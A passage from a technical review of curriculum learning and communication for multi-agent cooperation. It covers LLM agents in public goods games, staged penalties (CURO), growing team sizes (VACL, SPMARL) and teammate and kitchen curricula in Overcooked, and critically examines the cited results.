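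On average, then, people also lost more from punishment than they gained. But depending on the rules, its effect ranged from a 44% reduction in efficiency to a 43% improvement. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could communicate. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled that feature in the data given to their statistical model, the model's prediction error rose by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Punishment consistently worked better in groups that could chat. Longer games also made it more effective, but only when players could communicate.

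Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may use the chat to agree on how much everyone should give and whom to fine. A one-word channel, like the one in the Stag Hunt, would leave little room for such agreements. The two studies also differ in that Alsobay and colleagues asked how talk changes the effect of adding punishment, while Madmoun and Lahlou kept punishment in place and added talk. Language models might still gain from punishment if they could discuss it properly, but the falling payoffs show that a rise in contributions does not prove they have learned to use it.

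### Raising the multiplier to four

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a multiplier of 4.0, and contributions reached 100% when the agents could send messages. They repeated this version with three OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them, and the average payoff rose from 192.1 to 480.0. They took this to confirm that stronger models also need communication to overcome social dilemmas.

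At this multiplier, however, there is no social dilemma. Four players share the pot, so each token returns 1 to the player who gave it and 1 to each of the other three. A player who cares only about the current round's score is indifferent between giving 20 tokens and giving none, so any hope of a favour in return, or fear of a fine, is enough to make giving the better choice. A contributor doesn't face the stag hunter's risk either, since the token comes back whether or not the others contribute.

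Using a multiplier of 3.0 would better test whether talk helps when cooperation is more valuable. Each contributed token would return 0.75 tokens to its giver, so players would still gain by free riding, but if everyone contributed fully, their tokens would triple.

The payoff of 480 also conflicts with the stated rules. Madmoun and Lahlou treat it as the best possible result, but full contribution at this multiplier yields 80 tokens per round, or 800 over ten rounds. Six rounds would yield exactly 480, so these games may have been shorter than described. In six rounds, players would have ended with 120 tokens if no one contributed. Players without messages ended with 192.1, so they would have contributed at least a fifth of their tokens, even though their reported cooperation rate was 0%.

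The experiments at a multiplier of 1.6 must have lasted more than six rounds, because the maximum over six rounds would be 192, which is below the control group's average. One of the transcripts also comes from round 10. The length of the curriculum's third stage, a public goods game, is still uncertain, because the rules specify three rounds while Claude's lesson describes six. The payoffs in the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma are also inconsistent. Each player gets 3 points when everyone defects according to the published payoffs, but the players were told they would get 1. These discrepancies don't change which condition earned the most, but they make the curriculum hard to reproduce exactly. If the third stage is longer, cooperation also has more time to break down before Claude writes its lesson.

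Of the three OpenAI models, only o1-preview is a reasoning model, a newer type that works through a problem at length before answering. It played only the version with a multiplier of 4.0, in which players lost nothing by contributing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games where players earn more by keeping their tokens and can punish or reward one another. Success at 4.0 is therefore a poor guide to how reasoning models would behave at 1.6.

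### The number of model calls

Both approaches need additional calls to a language model. In the target game, each of the four players makes two decisions per round, one about contributing and one about fines, so a ten-round game takes 80 calls. If each player also sends a message before every round, the game takes 40 more calls, a 50% increase. In the three-round Stag Hunt, messages doubled the number of calls from 12 to 24.

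The full curriculum requires 6 calls for the two-player game, 12 for the four-player game and 12 for a three-round public goods game. Claude's lessons add 3, for a total of 33. With a six-round public goods game, the total is 45.

| Approach | Extra calls for the first target game | Extra calls for each later game |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before every round | 40 | 40 |
| Full curriculum | 33 to 45 | 0 if players reuse the lessons |
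| Direct precursor only | 13 to 25 | 0 if players reuse the lessons |

For a single game, messages and the full curriculum need about the same number of extra calls. Over a hundred games, messages need 4,000 extra calls, while the curriculum still needs only 33 to 45 if players can reuse the same lessons. Players in the experiment did not reuse lessons, because each trial produced its own. Lessons also add a few sentences to the prompt in each of the 80 ordinary calls, which slightly increases the compute each call uses.

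At a multiplier of 1.6, neither expense left the players better off. Messages at least raised contributions, so they might be worth paying for when players cannot fine each other.

### Other lessons and further training

Madmoun and Lahlou name several alternatives they did not test: starting the curriculum with coordination games, having people write the lessons, and fine-tuning the models instead of adding text to their prompts.

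No one appears to have tested a curriculum that starts with coordination games. Lessons from a successful Stag Hunt would presumably encourage players to trust each other, which might prevent the early collapse in contributions. The lessons could also mislead players, because trust doesn't remove the gain from free riding.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing human-written lessons. It used prompts that told a model to play something like tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The prompts worked in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model could apply the advice almost mechanically. They did not produce reliable cooperation in two harder games, where players divide items they may value differently and the model had to work out what counted as cooperating.

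Piche and colleagues focused mainly on fine-tuning, and their results show that it can easily make models less cooperative. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward each model for its own score, every model they tried became greedy in all three games. Before this training, the models had cooperated some of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which compares each player's results with what that player could have expected. Training strengthens the learner's actions that also benefit its partner if the learner has recently done better than expected, and weakens them if it has done worse. The learner comes to reward partners who treat it well and withhold cooperation from those who don't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with each other, compared with 1.0 for models trained without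 it. In one of the division games, they reached about 86% of the highest possible joint payoff, and players who always demanded everything gained little against them.

Two of eight training runs with this method still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed answers. Their games also had only two players. There, a player can easily withhold cooperation from a free rider, but in a four-player public goods game, doing so also hurts the other two contributors.

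Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning instead of rewards. They collected the examples in a public goods game without punishment and kept those with reasoning about long-term benefits. When players could see the last 80 rounds, the training raised cooperation in that game from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not in the training data: from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players make claims for money and each is tempted to undercut the other.

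Experience of one social dilemma can therefore improve a model's play in others, whereas Claude's lessons had the opposite effect. The examples that Liu and colleagues selected were about the value of future rounds, while Claude's lessons were about the lack of them. The games differed in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' games, every round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the prompts told players this, so they had no fixed last round to reason back from.

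It is less certain that the model learned to think ahead. Although Liu and colleagues did not select examples by the action taken, 98% of those they kept ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. That habit would earn high payoffs when the model's partners are copies of itself, but it would reduce the model's payoff in a group with one determined free rider, which the tests did not include.

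## Making cooperation harder step by step in reinforcement learning

In most work on curricula for teams of reinforcement learners, all the agents share one team reward, so none can gain by free riding. Their difficulty is exploration, since they begin by acting at random and seldom cooperate by accident. They may also be penalized when only some of them try to cooperate. As a result, they may never discover that cooperation earns more reward. A curriculum can make this discovery easier by starting with a version of the task that has small penalties for failed attempts or requires less coordination.

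### Why predators stop hunting

Shi and colleagues study this problem in a simulated hunt on a grid. When two predators catch a prey together, the team earns 10 points. When one tries alone, the team loses 2. If a partner joins with probability q, an attempt earns on average

10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2

points, while leaving the prey alone earns nothing. Trying therefore pays only if the partner joins more than one time in six.

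That is far below the 0.67 needed in the Stag Hunt, but beginners still miss it. In the usual version of this task, a predator can move in four directions, wait, or catch. A partner that chooses among these six actions at random joins one time in six, so an attempt with one partner beside the same prey only breaks even on average. An attempt with no partner nearby always loses 2 points. Catching therefore looks bad on average, and the predators do it less, which lowers q and makes the next attempt even worse. This is relative overgeneralization, the same drift that leads beginners in the Stag Hunt to choose hare.

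The same thing can happen without a grid or any movement. *Climbing* is a classic two-player game in which both players receive the number in the cell they jointly choose. *QSIM* (2026) uses these payoffs:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| First player: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First player: C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a partner choosing at random, the first player averages 3.7 points with A, −7.7 with B and −6.3 with C. The second player averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. They therefore start with A and C, which scores 5. The second player can then raise the score to 6 by switching to B, and the first can raise it to 7 by also switching to B. They get stuck there because, although the best combination scores 11, a player who moves toward it alone lowers the score to −30.

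### Shrinking the penalty and restoring it

Shi and colleagues proposed CURO in December 2022 and last revised it in September 2024. The method changes the hunt's penalty. If a lone attempt loses p points instead of 2, trying is worthwhile when the partner joins with a probability above p/(10 + p). This threshold is 1/11 for a penalty of 1 and 1/21 for a penalty of 0.5. With no penalty, any chance of a joint catch makes trying worthwhile.

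The designer makes several source tasks that differ from the target only in the penalty and orders them from mildest to harshest. The predators train on each task in turn, carrying what they have learned into the next, until they can handle the target. By the time they face the full penalty, they should be joining each other far more than one time in six, so catching is still the right choice.

This works well in the hunt because the safe alternative earns nothing. In the climbing game, replacing both −30s with zeros would make exploring much less risky, since a mistaken switch would lose 7 points instead of 37. But the second player would still prefer B with a random partner (4.3 on average, compared with 3.7 for A), and the 7-point outcome would still be stable, so the designer would probably have to change some of the other rewards as well.

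### Why the predators keep their old experience

Shi and colleagues first applied the curriculum to QMIX, a popular learning method for teams. In QMIX, each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and another network combines these estimates into a prediction of the team's reward. The network is restricted so that a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the prediction, which lets each agent choose its best action separately once training ends. The restriction also prevents QMIX from representing the most important fact in the hunt, that catching is good when the partner does it too and bad otherwise. QMIX instead learns something closer to an average of the two cases.

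CURO carries the value function and the replay buffer from one task to the next. The value function is the trained network that holds these estimates, and the replay buffer is a store of past steps that QMIX samples at random to learn from.

Without the inherited buffer, the agents could easily lose the value function they learned on earlier tasks. They still explore when they enter a new task, so their first experience there includes many lone attempts, now at a higher penalty. If the buffer held only this new experience, training could push the estimated value of catching below zero before the predators had made enough joint catches to keep it positive. The inherited buffer already contains many joint catches, and those records are still correct because a joint catch earns 10 points at every stage. The stored lone attempts are out of date because they show the old, smaller penalty. This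 makes the agents somewhat too willing to attempt a catch, which helps at the start of a harder task, and new experience gradually replaces the old records.

### Results in the hunt, StarCraft and MuJoCo

Shi and colleagues ran the hunt with 8 predators on a 10×10 grid, then ran a harder version with 16 predators on a 16×16 grid, where each catch required three predators. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

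Requiring a third predator makes cooperation much harder. If the payoffs stay the same and two partners must each join independently, the condition becomes q² > 1/6, so each must join more than 41% of the time. Two partners acting randomly from the right positions would both join in only one of 36 attempts, and the average loss would be 1.7 points per attempt.

Agents trained with QMIX learned to hunt together with the curriculum but not without it. Shi and colleagues also tested QPLEX and WQMIX, two later methods that loosen QMIX's restriction in different ways. Both can overcome milder versions of the problem, but they failed when the penalty was severe.

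The curriculum also improved performance in StarCraft II, where the agents control individual units in small battles. A similar trap arises if the team loses points for its own casualties, because staying out of the fight is then the safe choice. The 2024 revision extended the curriculum to HAPPO and HATRPO, which adjust the agents' behaviour directly instead of deriving it from value estimates, and to robot bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and performance improved there too. Methods like HAPPO and HATRPO normally learn only from fresh experience and keep no replay buffer, so most of the benefit presumably came from the transferred networks.

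The curriculum requires many training runs. Suppose a designer tries the target task first, then retries it after each source task to check whether the agents can now solve it. With n source tasks, this takes up to 2n + 1 full runs, n on source tasks and n + 1 on the target. Three source tasks take up to seven runs, or 35 with five seeds. A learning curve that starts at the last run omits the earlier ones. However, the same total amount of training on the target alone would not necessarily work, because predators that have stopped trying to catch anything gather no new evidence about catching.

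Other researchers change the learner instead of the task. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) have each agent sample several states that might follow its action and learn from the most valuable one. The agent in effect assumes that its partners will do their part. This optimism is risky in a noisy environment, where a good outcome may be due to luck rather than to the partners.

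*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) instead builds a network that represents how the agents' actions depend on one another. In one test, a penalty for failed coordination pushed every baseline into relative overgeneralization, but not the new method. Without the links between agents, it failed in the same way as independent learners. Both remedies need only a single training run on the target task. Neither appears to have been compared with CURO in published work, so it is unclear whether staged penalties are still worth the extra training in the kind of task Shi and colleagues designed them for.

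### Raising the number of partners a task requires

While the reward in the hunt misleads the learners, learners in other tasks hardly ever receive a reward. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, trained 30 simulated rovers to visit eight points of interest. In the target task, a point counted only when six rovers were within range of it at the same time.

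Rewards are much rarer when six rovers must be near a point than when one is enough. As a rough calculation, if each of the 30 rovers independently has a 5% chance of being near a given point, at least one is there 79% of the time, but six or more are there only about 0.3% of the time. Five rovers at a point earn the same reward as none, so the reward doesn't show the team when it is close.

Rockefeller and colleagues began with a requirement of one rover and raised it to six in five steps, spending 2,000 generations on the easier versions. (They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the neural networks that score well, so "generations" take the place of training steps.) A second curriculum kept the requirement at six and enlarged the map, from size 10 to size 50, also over 2,000 generations. They tried each curriculum with two kinds of reward and averaged the scores over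 50 trials:

| Curriculum | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| More rovers required at each stage | 9 | 14 |
| Larger map at each stage | 10 | 14 |

The difference reward gives each rover the team's score minus the score the team would have had with that rover's behaviour replaced by a default. When exactly six rovers gather at a point, each gets credit for it, because the point would not have counted if any one of them had been missing. When nine gather, each gets little or none. A rover can therefore learn from the difference reward whether it is needed, which it cannot learn from the team's score. But when only five gather, removing one changes nothing, so the difference reward gives no more signal than the team reward. This explains why the difference reward scored 0 without a curriculum.

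The paper reports gains of up to 56%. This figure matches the rise from 9 to 14, which comes from adding difference rewards to an existing curriculum, rather than from the curriculum itself. The curriculum accounts for the earlier rise from 0 to 9, which can't be expressed as a percentage increase because it starts from zero.

The second curriculum did as well as the first even though it never lowered the number of partners required. On a small map, six rovers often end up near the same point by accident. In both curricula, untrained rovers sometimes succeed, so the algorithm has successful behavior to select.

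### Adding agents to the team

A designer can also start with a small team and enlarge it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this with an algorithm called VACL in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021). Their main test was Simple-Spread, in which n agents have to occupy n landmarks without colliding. Their version gives a positive reward only when every landmark is occupied.

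VACL works at two levels. For a given team size, it starts with easy layouts, such as one with an agent beside each landmark. Once the agents reliably solve a layout, VACL generates slight variations of it to gradually extend the range of layouts they can solve. When it started from layouts the team could only partly solve, it clearly failed because too many of the new layouts were impossible for the team.

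At the upper level, VACL enlarges the team, usually by doubling it. At first nearly all the training games have the old team size, and the share with the new size grows gradually. Chen and colleagues also tried an abrupt switch, from four agents to eight in Simple-Spread and from two to four in a ball-pushing task. Performance dropped sharply at the switch, and the final results were worse than with the gradual change, especially in the ball-pushing task.

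With 100 agents, VACL covered 98% of the landmarks. The best earlier figure was 89%, from ATOC, a method in which agents send each other messages. The curriculum did better than communication on the same task, but the comparison is indirect because Chen and colleagues could not get ATOC's code. They matched its published environment and compared their result with its published number. ATOC had the easier reward, which gave regular feedback on progress, but VACL used one network for every agent, so each new agent started with what the others had learned. With 24 agents, VACL covered 97.6%, against 56.8% for the evolutionary population curriculum, which doubles the team abruptly but also trains separate networks.

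In another task, agents had to lock every box in a room and return to where they started. Two agents with two boxes succeeded 97.3% of the time after 180 million training steps, while none of the alternatives averaged more than about 5%. Four agents with four boxes reached 97.0% after 230 million steps in total. Doubling the agents before the boxes worked much better than the reverse, probably because the intermediate stage then had more agents than boxes.

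With both staged training and traces, Aina and Ha's tunnel robots could work in teams of up to eight without jamming. Eight robots delivered 110 pellets per episode, compared with 35 for independent learners. But four robots delivered 115, so doubling the team did not increase deliveries. Aina and Ha tested the traces without the curriculum but did not test the curriculum alone, so how much each contributed to the eight-robot result is unknown.

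Aina and Ha also report that adding robots in sequence shortened training considerably, but the saving seems more modest judging by their other figures. Training time grows in proportion to the number of robots learning at once, at about twelve hours each, so eight together would take about 96 hours. Training a pair and then adding six newcomers would take just as long unless each newcomer learned faster than the first robots did. Newcomers could plausibly learn faster, since they join a team that already works. Aina and Ha still list the growth in training time with team size as something to improve.

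### When a larger team makes the task easier

Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, show that a task can be harder for a small team than for a large one, contrary to the assumption behind all these curricula. They used a version of Simple-Spread with eight landmarks at every stage and a reward only when at least four had an agent on them. Twenty agents moving at random will often meet that condition but a few agents hardly ever will, so a curriculum that starts with a few agents starts with the hardest version of the task.

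Their alternative, SPMARL, chooses the team size automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over team sizes and shifts it toward the sizes where the value function's predictions are most wrong:

LP(c) = ½ E[(R − V)²]

Here c is the team size, R is the reward that followed, V is the reward the network predicted, and E is the average over training steps. A large error suggests that the agents still have something to learn at that size. Choosing the sizes with the highest scores would work less well, because agents in a huge team can succeed without skill and so learn nothing. Once average performance passes a threshold, usually 80% of the reward expected on the target, the distribution moves toward the target size.

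Zhao and colleagues compared this with a fixed schedule of team sizes and with a version of VACL that they adapted to choose the number of agents. The scores are averages over the whole of training, so they credit both fast learning and a good final result:

| Target task | No curriculum | Fixed schedule | Adapted VACL | SPMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-Spread, 8 agents | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 33.4 |
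| XOR game, 20 players | 0 | 26.8 | 0 | 143.1 |
| StarCraft win rate, 5 against 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| StarCraft win rate, 8 against 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

In the XOR game, each of N players picks one of N actions, and the team scores only if all the picks differ. Two random players succeed half the time, ten succeed about once in 2,800 attempts, and twenty about once in 43 million. The game has no penalty and no tempting safe option, so the only difficulty is finding a success by chance. Small teams do have an easier task in this game, and players trained on the fixed schedule, which went from few players to many, eventually found the solution.

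The same few-to-many schedule scored zero in Simple-Spread, although Chen and colleagues had succeeded with growing teams. Chen and colleagues, however, added landmarks along with agents and began with layouts that the agents could solve almost immediately, while Zhao and colleagues kept the landmarks fixed and varied only the number of agents. The poor results for VACL in the table are therefore not a test of the original method, which also controlled the layouts.

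Automatic selection is not always needed either. In the 2022 draft of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also drew the team size at random, with an average of about 11 agents. This worked surprisingly well in Simple-Spread but failed completely in a ten-player XOR game. A crude curriculum can work well if the designer knows whether small or large teams are easier, but after a wrong guess it may be no better than no curriculum.

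### Newer curricula for robots and traffic lights

More recent curricula mostly vary the physics or layout of the task instead of a penalty for failed cooperation. In *Co-jump* (2026), two four-legged robots learn a joint jump to a target 0.8 metres high, starting under weaker gravity. The success rate collapsed when the researchers removed either this stage or a second curriculum, which varied how the robots started. Without the weaker-gravity stage, one robot still reached 1.06 metres but landed 0.82 metres from the target. The researchers explain that under full gravity so few combinations of movements work that the robots never reach the target and so never receive its reward, a problem the rovers also had.

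*IMAGINE* (2026) trains agents to explore indoor spaces together. With a 3-point penalty for collisions, the agents learned to stand still, much as predators learn to leave prey alone when lone catches are penalized. Training on one level at a time worked better than training on all of them at once. It also helped to require repeated success before moving on, since a team can succeed once by luck. When the goal was to cover 90% of a level, requiring 15 successes worked better than requiring 10, and requiring only one worked worst.

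Curricula seem to matter less when the target task already provides useful feedback. *cMALC-D* (2025) has a language model choose the traffic conditions in which a network of traffic lights trains. This method matched or beat the other curricula on three road networks. But training with no curriculum often came second, particularly on two of the networks, ahead of several established methods for choosing tasks. The paper suggests this is because those methods use value estimates to judge which task would be most useful, and the estimates are unreliable while the other agents keep changing. SPMARL also depends on such estimates, so its success in StarCraft may not carry over to every team.

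### Source tasks that an agent can solve alone

A source task can be so easy that it no longer requires cooperation. In the rovers' first stage, a single rover was enough. *CM3* (2018) deliberately starts with such a task, in which each agent learns to reach its own goal alone before joining the others. *CM3* argues that an agent that cannot make progress by itself rarely reaches the situations where cooperation matters, such as two cars needing to swap lanes. The method learned significantly faster than QMIX in four of five environments, and the solo stage needed orders of magnitude fewer training samples than the full task.

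That approach suits tasks in which each agent has something worthwhile to do alone, but it may teach agents not to cooperate if cooperation is optional. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) found that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever it is available. It also points out that popular task generators do not check whether a task requires cooperation. They may accept a kitchen or a maze because the team can solve it, even though one agent could do all the work. The paper's own generator uses a solver that checks whether a layout can be completed and certifies what cooperation it requires.

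The solo stage did not hurt the rovers' training, probably because driving to a point remained useful and later stages stopped rewarding them for going alone. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) trained pursuers for a chase in which a fast pursuer can run its target down alone, but a slow one needs partners to cut off the escape. Pursuers trained with their curriculum caught an evader moving at twice their speed. The best alternative method failed even when its pursuers had 80% of the evader's speed.

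## Training with a sequence of teammates in Overcooked

A designer can also keep the task fixed and change the learner's teammate. In competitive games, agents usually train against increasingly strong opponents, because they soon stop learning from beating weak ones. The right order is less obvious when the other player is a teammate. A beginner paired with a strong teammate receives rewards early, but the teammate may finish the task before the beginner has done anything useful.

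*Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out which teammates, in which order, teach an agent to cooperate. Training with skilled teammates first and unskilled ones later gave a higher final reward than the reverse order, but the difference probably had more to do with the last teammate than with what the agent had learned.

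### Three frozen teammates

The experiment used Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game that Micah Carroll and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks sharing a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points, and both cooks learn from the team's total. Neither cook has a fixed role, so a good one can do everything while the other stands idle.

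Bhati and colleagues first trained two beginners together for 10,000 episodes, each a game of up to 500 steps. They saved copies of one of the two after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes. These copies, which did not learn any further, served as the low-, medium- and high-skilled teammates.

New students then trained from scratch. Some kept the same teammate throughout. Students on the rising order spent 3,333 episodes with the low-skilled teammate, 3,333 with the medium-skilled one and the last 3,334 with the high-skilled one, while students on the falling order trained with them in reverse. For comparison, some students trained with another beginner. Each arrangement ran with five random seeds.

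Teams with any of the three frozen teammates earned a higher reward than teams of two beginners, perhaps because a partner that never changes is easier to learn with. Team reward was highest with the low-skilled teammate and lowest with the high-skilled one, but students paired with the low-skilled teammate earned almost nothing themselves. Students paired with the medium-skilled teammate earned the most individually, and their team reward was close to the highest by the end of training.

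Both sequences also beat training with a beginner. The rising order was ahead at first, but the falling order overtook it two-thirds of the way through training. Bhati and colleagues concluded that the falling order was the better curriculum, but training with a single medium-skilled teammate was better than either.

### Why the falling order finished ahead

Bhati and colleagues measured reward during training, with whichever teammate was present. Any beginner scores best with the low-skilled teammate, who comes first in the rising order and last in the falling one. The two reward curves would therefore cross even if the order made no difference to what the students learned. They crossed just as the falling-order students met the low-skilled teammate and the rising-order students met the high-skilled one. Bhati and colleagues mention that the last teammate might explain the result.

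A fairer test would freeze the students after training and pair each of them with the same partners, including some that none of them had trained with. Without such a test, the experiment shows which pairs score well together but provides very little evidence about which sequence of teammates teaches cooperation.

The students' own rewards are also hard to interpret because they count only the soups a student delivers. Bhati and colleagues describe the students paired with the low-skilled teammate as "lazy". That may be right, but a student that filled the pot and left every delivery to its teammate would also have earned nothing.

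It is also odd that the least trained teammate was the best. Bhati and colleagues used training time to measure skill, but the two may not match. During its first 2,000 episodes, the future teammate worked beside a partner that still made many moves at random, so it may have learned to do the whole job alone. By 10,000 episodes its partner was competent, and it may have come to rely on that partner for half the work, in which case it would do badly with a beginner. Pairing each frozen teammate with a cook that never moves would test this guess.

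### Unfamiliar teammates

Later researchers usually test their agents with partners not seen in training. Many also train with teammates of mixed skill, but no longer in a set order. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, saves copies of agents at several stages of training, much as Bhati and colleagues did, and trains a new agent with all of them. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 such partners, draws one at random for each episode, and keeps a separate set for testing.

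Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, let an algorithm choose the teammates instead. Each candidate is a copy of the learner that acts at random with probability ε. The algorithm draws ε from between 0 and 1 and sometimes biases the random moves, for example toward the left. It then runs ten trial games with each candidate and trains the learner with those whose scores vary most.

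Variance is a rough measure of how much there is to learn. If a pair either fails completely or earns R points, and succeeds with probability p, the variance of its score is

p(1 − p)R².

This is zero when the pair always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time.

The test partners included scripted cooks that only handle onions, planners modelled on human play, and agents trained to be competent but hard to work with. These are the average rewards over five kitchens, with training and testing in the same kitchen:

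| Teammates during training | Reward with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|
| Copies of the learner | 40.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 45.2 |
| Diluted copies, fixed ε | 76.8 |
| Diluted copies, drawn at random | 90.0 |
| Diluted copies, chosen by variance | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement came from varying the teammates. Choosing them instead of drawing them at random added only 4.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either score. In a study with 12 people, the full method also scored higher than three alternatives, but the study did not compare it with random drawing.

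Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that competent partners help more early in training and more random ones help more later. This may not support the falling order, because a diluted copy improves whenever the learner does. A teammate with a higher ε late in training may therefore still be a better cook than one with a low ε at the start. The best mixture also depended on the kitchen. The algorithm favoured near-copies of the learner where the cooks had to coordinate closely, and more random teammates in more forgiving kitchens.

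### Unfamiliar kitchens

An agent that can work with new partners may still fail in a new kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had trained in one kitchen with varied or partly random partners. These agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the teammates, training their agent only with copies of itself in randomly generated kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, which they had kept out of training, it worked better with new partners than did agents that had trained there with a varied population. In a study with 80 people, it outscored fictitious co-play. It scored below the method with a fixed share of random moves, which had trained in the test kitchens, but people rated it a better partner and collided with it less. Avoiding collisions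 is presumably useful in any kitchen and with any partner.

Automatic curricula try to improve on this random variation by choosing each kitchen according to how the learner is doing. Many rely on regret, the gap between the best reward an agent could earn in a kitchen and the reward the learner earns. The best possible reward is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, compared three of these methods with random kitchens. PLR replays the random kitchens with the highest scores, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. PAIRED trains a separate network to design kitchens. Each method trained agents for about 400 million steps with five seeds. The agents then played with partners from their own training, in the five standard kitchens and in 32 others, mostly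 mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple one. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried several neural networks, including a mixture of experts, which divides its work among smaller sub-networks:

| Training kitchens | Standard kitchens, ordinary network | Standard kitchens, mixture of experts | Altered kitchens, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.84 | 4.21 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
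| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 | 19.9 |
| The five standard kitchens | 204.44 | 216.76 | – |

PLR and ACCEL did much worse than training in random kitchens. PAIRED did better than random training, but only with the mixture of experts, and even then its agents delivered about two soups in every three games, while agents trained in the standard kitchens delivered nearly eleven per game. In the altered kitchens, PAIRED led overall, but random training did better in three of the five groups, including both groups of narrow kitchens.

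The best PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than a random agent when playing with unfamiliar partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect that the training kitchens were too open and simple to require much cooperation.

Two differences may explain why random kitchens worked so well for Jha and colleagues and so badly in the Challenge. Jha and colleagues' generator reused the walls of the five standard kitchens and produced only solvable kitchens, whereas about a quarter of the random kitchens in the Challenge were unsolvable. Jha and colleagues also trained for 3 billion steps. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained agents by Jha's method and tested them in the 32 altered kitchens, the agents averaged only 0.46 points. Random variation seems to help mainly when the training kitchens resemble the ones the agent will face.

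### New teammates in new kitchens

How a curriculum scores kitchens matters at least as much as whether there is one. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses the team's reward as the score instead of regret. Its algorithm keeps a list of low-scoring kitchens for each teammate and prioritizes the teammate and kitchens with the lowest rewards. The teammates are earlier, frozen copies of the learner, and all 6,000 training kitchens are solvable.

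You et al. tested the agents in five new kitchens. Paired with a program that imitates human play, agents trained with their reward-based curriculum did better in all five than agents trained on random kitchens or with either of two regret-based curricula. Paired with 20 human volunteers, they did better in every kitchen except the hardest. When the AI agents played with one another, both regret-based curricula led to worse results than random kitchens. One of the two had shifted toward easy kitchens during training, while the reward-based curriculum shifted toward harder ones.

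Agents trained in random kitchens played only with current copies of themselves, so some of the advantage over them may have come from the older teammates. The comparison between regret and reward as scores is better controlled, because switching PLR from regret to reward improved its results in all five kitchens. You et al. acknowledge that a low reward may just mean that a kitchen is too hard to learn from.

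Variance avoids that problem, since a pair that always fails has a variance of zero. In *Unsupervised Partner Design*, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended their method to choose teammates and kitchens together. They divided the variance by the square of the average reward, so that kitchens with large rewards would not dominate. After a billion training steps, they tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in three new kitchens:

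| Training kitchens | Teammates | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Copies of the learner | 23.9 |
| Chosen automatically | Diluted copies, fixed ε | 44.0 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 49.9 |
| Chosen together with the teammates | Chosen together with the kitchens | 58.9 |

Here the automatic curriculum beat random variation by 9 points, or 18%, and scored higher in all three kitchens. Choosing only the kitchens did worse than choosing nothing, so a curriculum over tasks did not make up for a lack of variety in the teammates. The average score in the hardest kitchen was still only 17.1 points, less than one soup per game.

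Random sampling has also improved since then. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of agents in random kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each. A new agent then practised with these frozen copies in random kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next step, which is difficult without anticipating the teammate's move. Removing this prediction task lowered the new agent's scores with unfamiliar agents.

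Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two of the standard kitchens. This agent earned the highest average reward, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens and it had not. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, Jha's method earned about half as much with new partners and new goal positions, so training in many environments was evidently not enough there.

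The early, middle and late copies are much like Bhati and colleagues' three teammates, but the new agent met them in no particular order. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with a rising or falling order, or with an automatic curriculum.

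## Training self-interested agents against varied opponents

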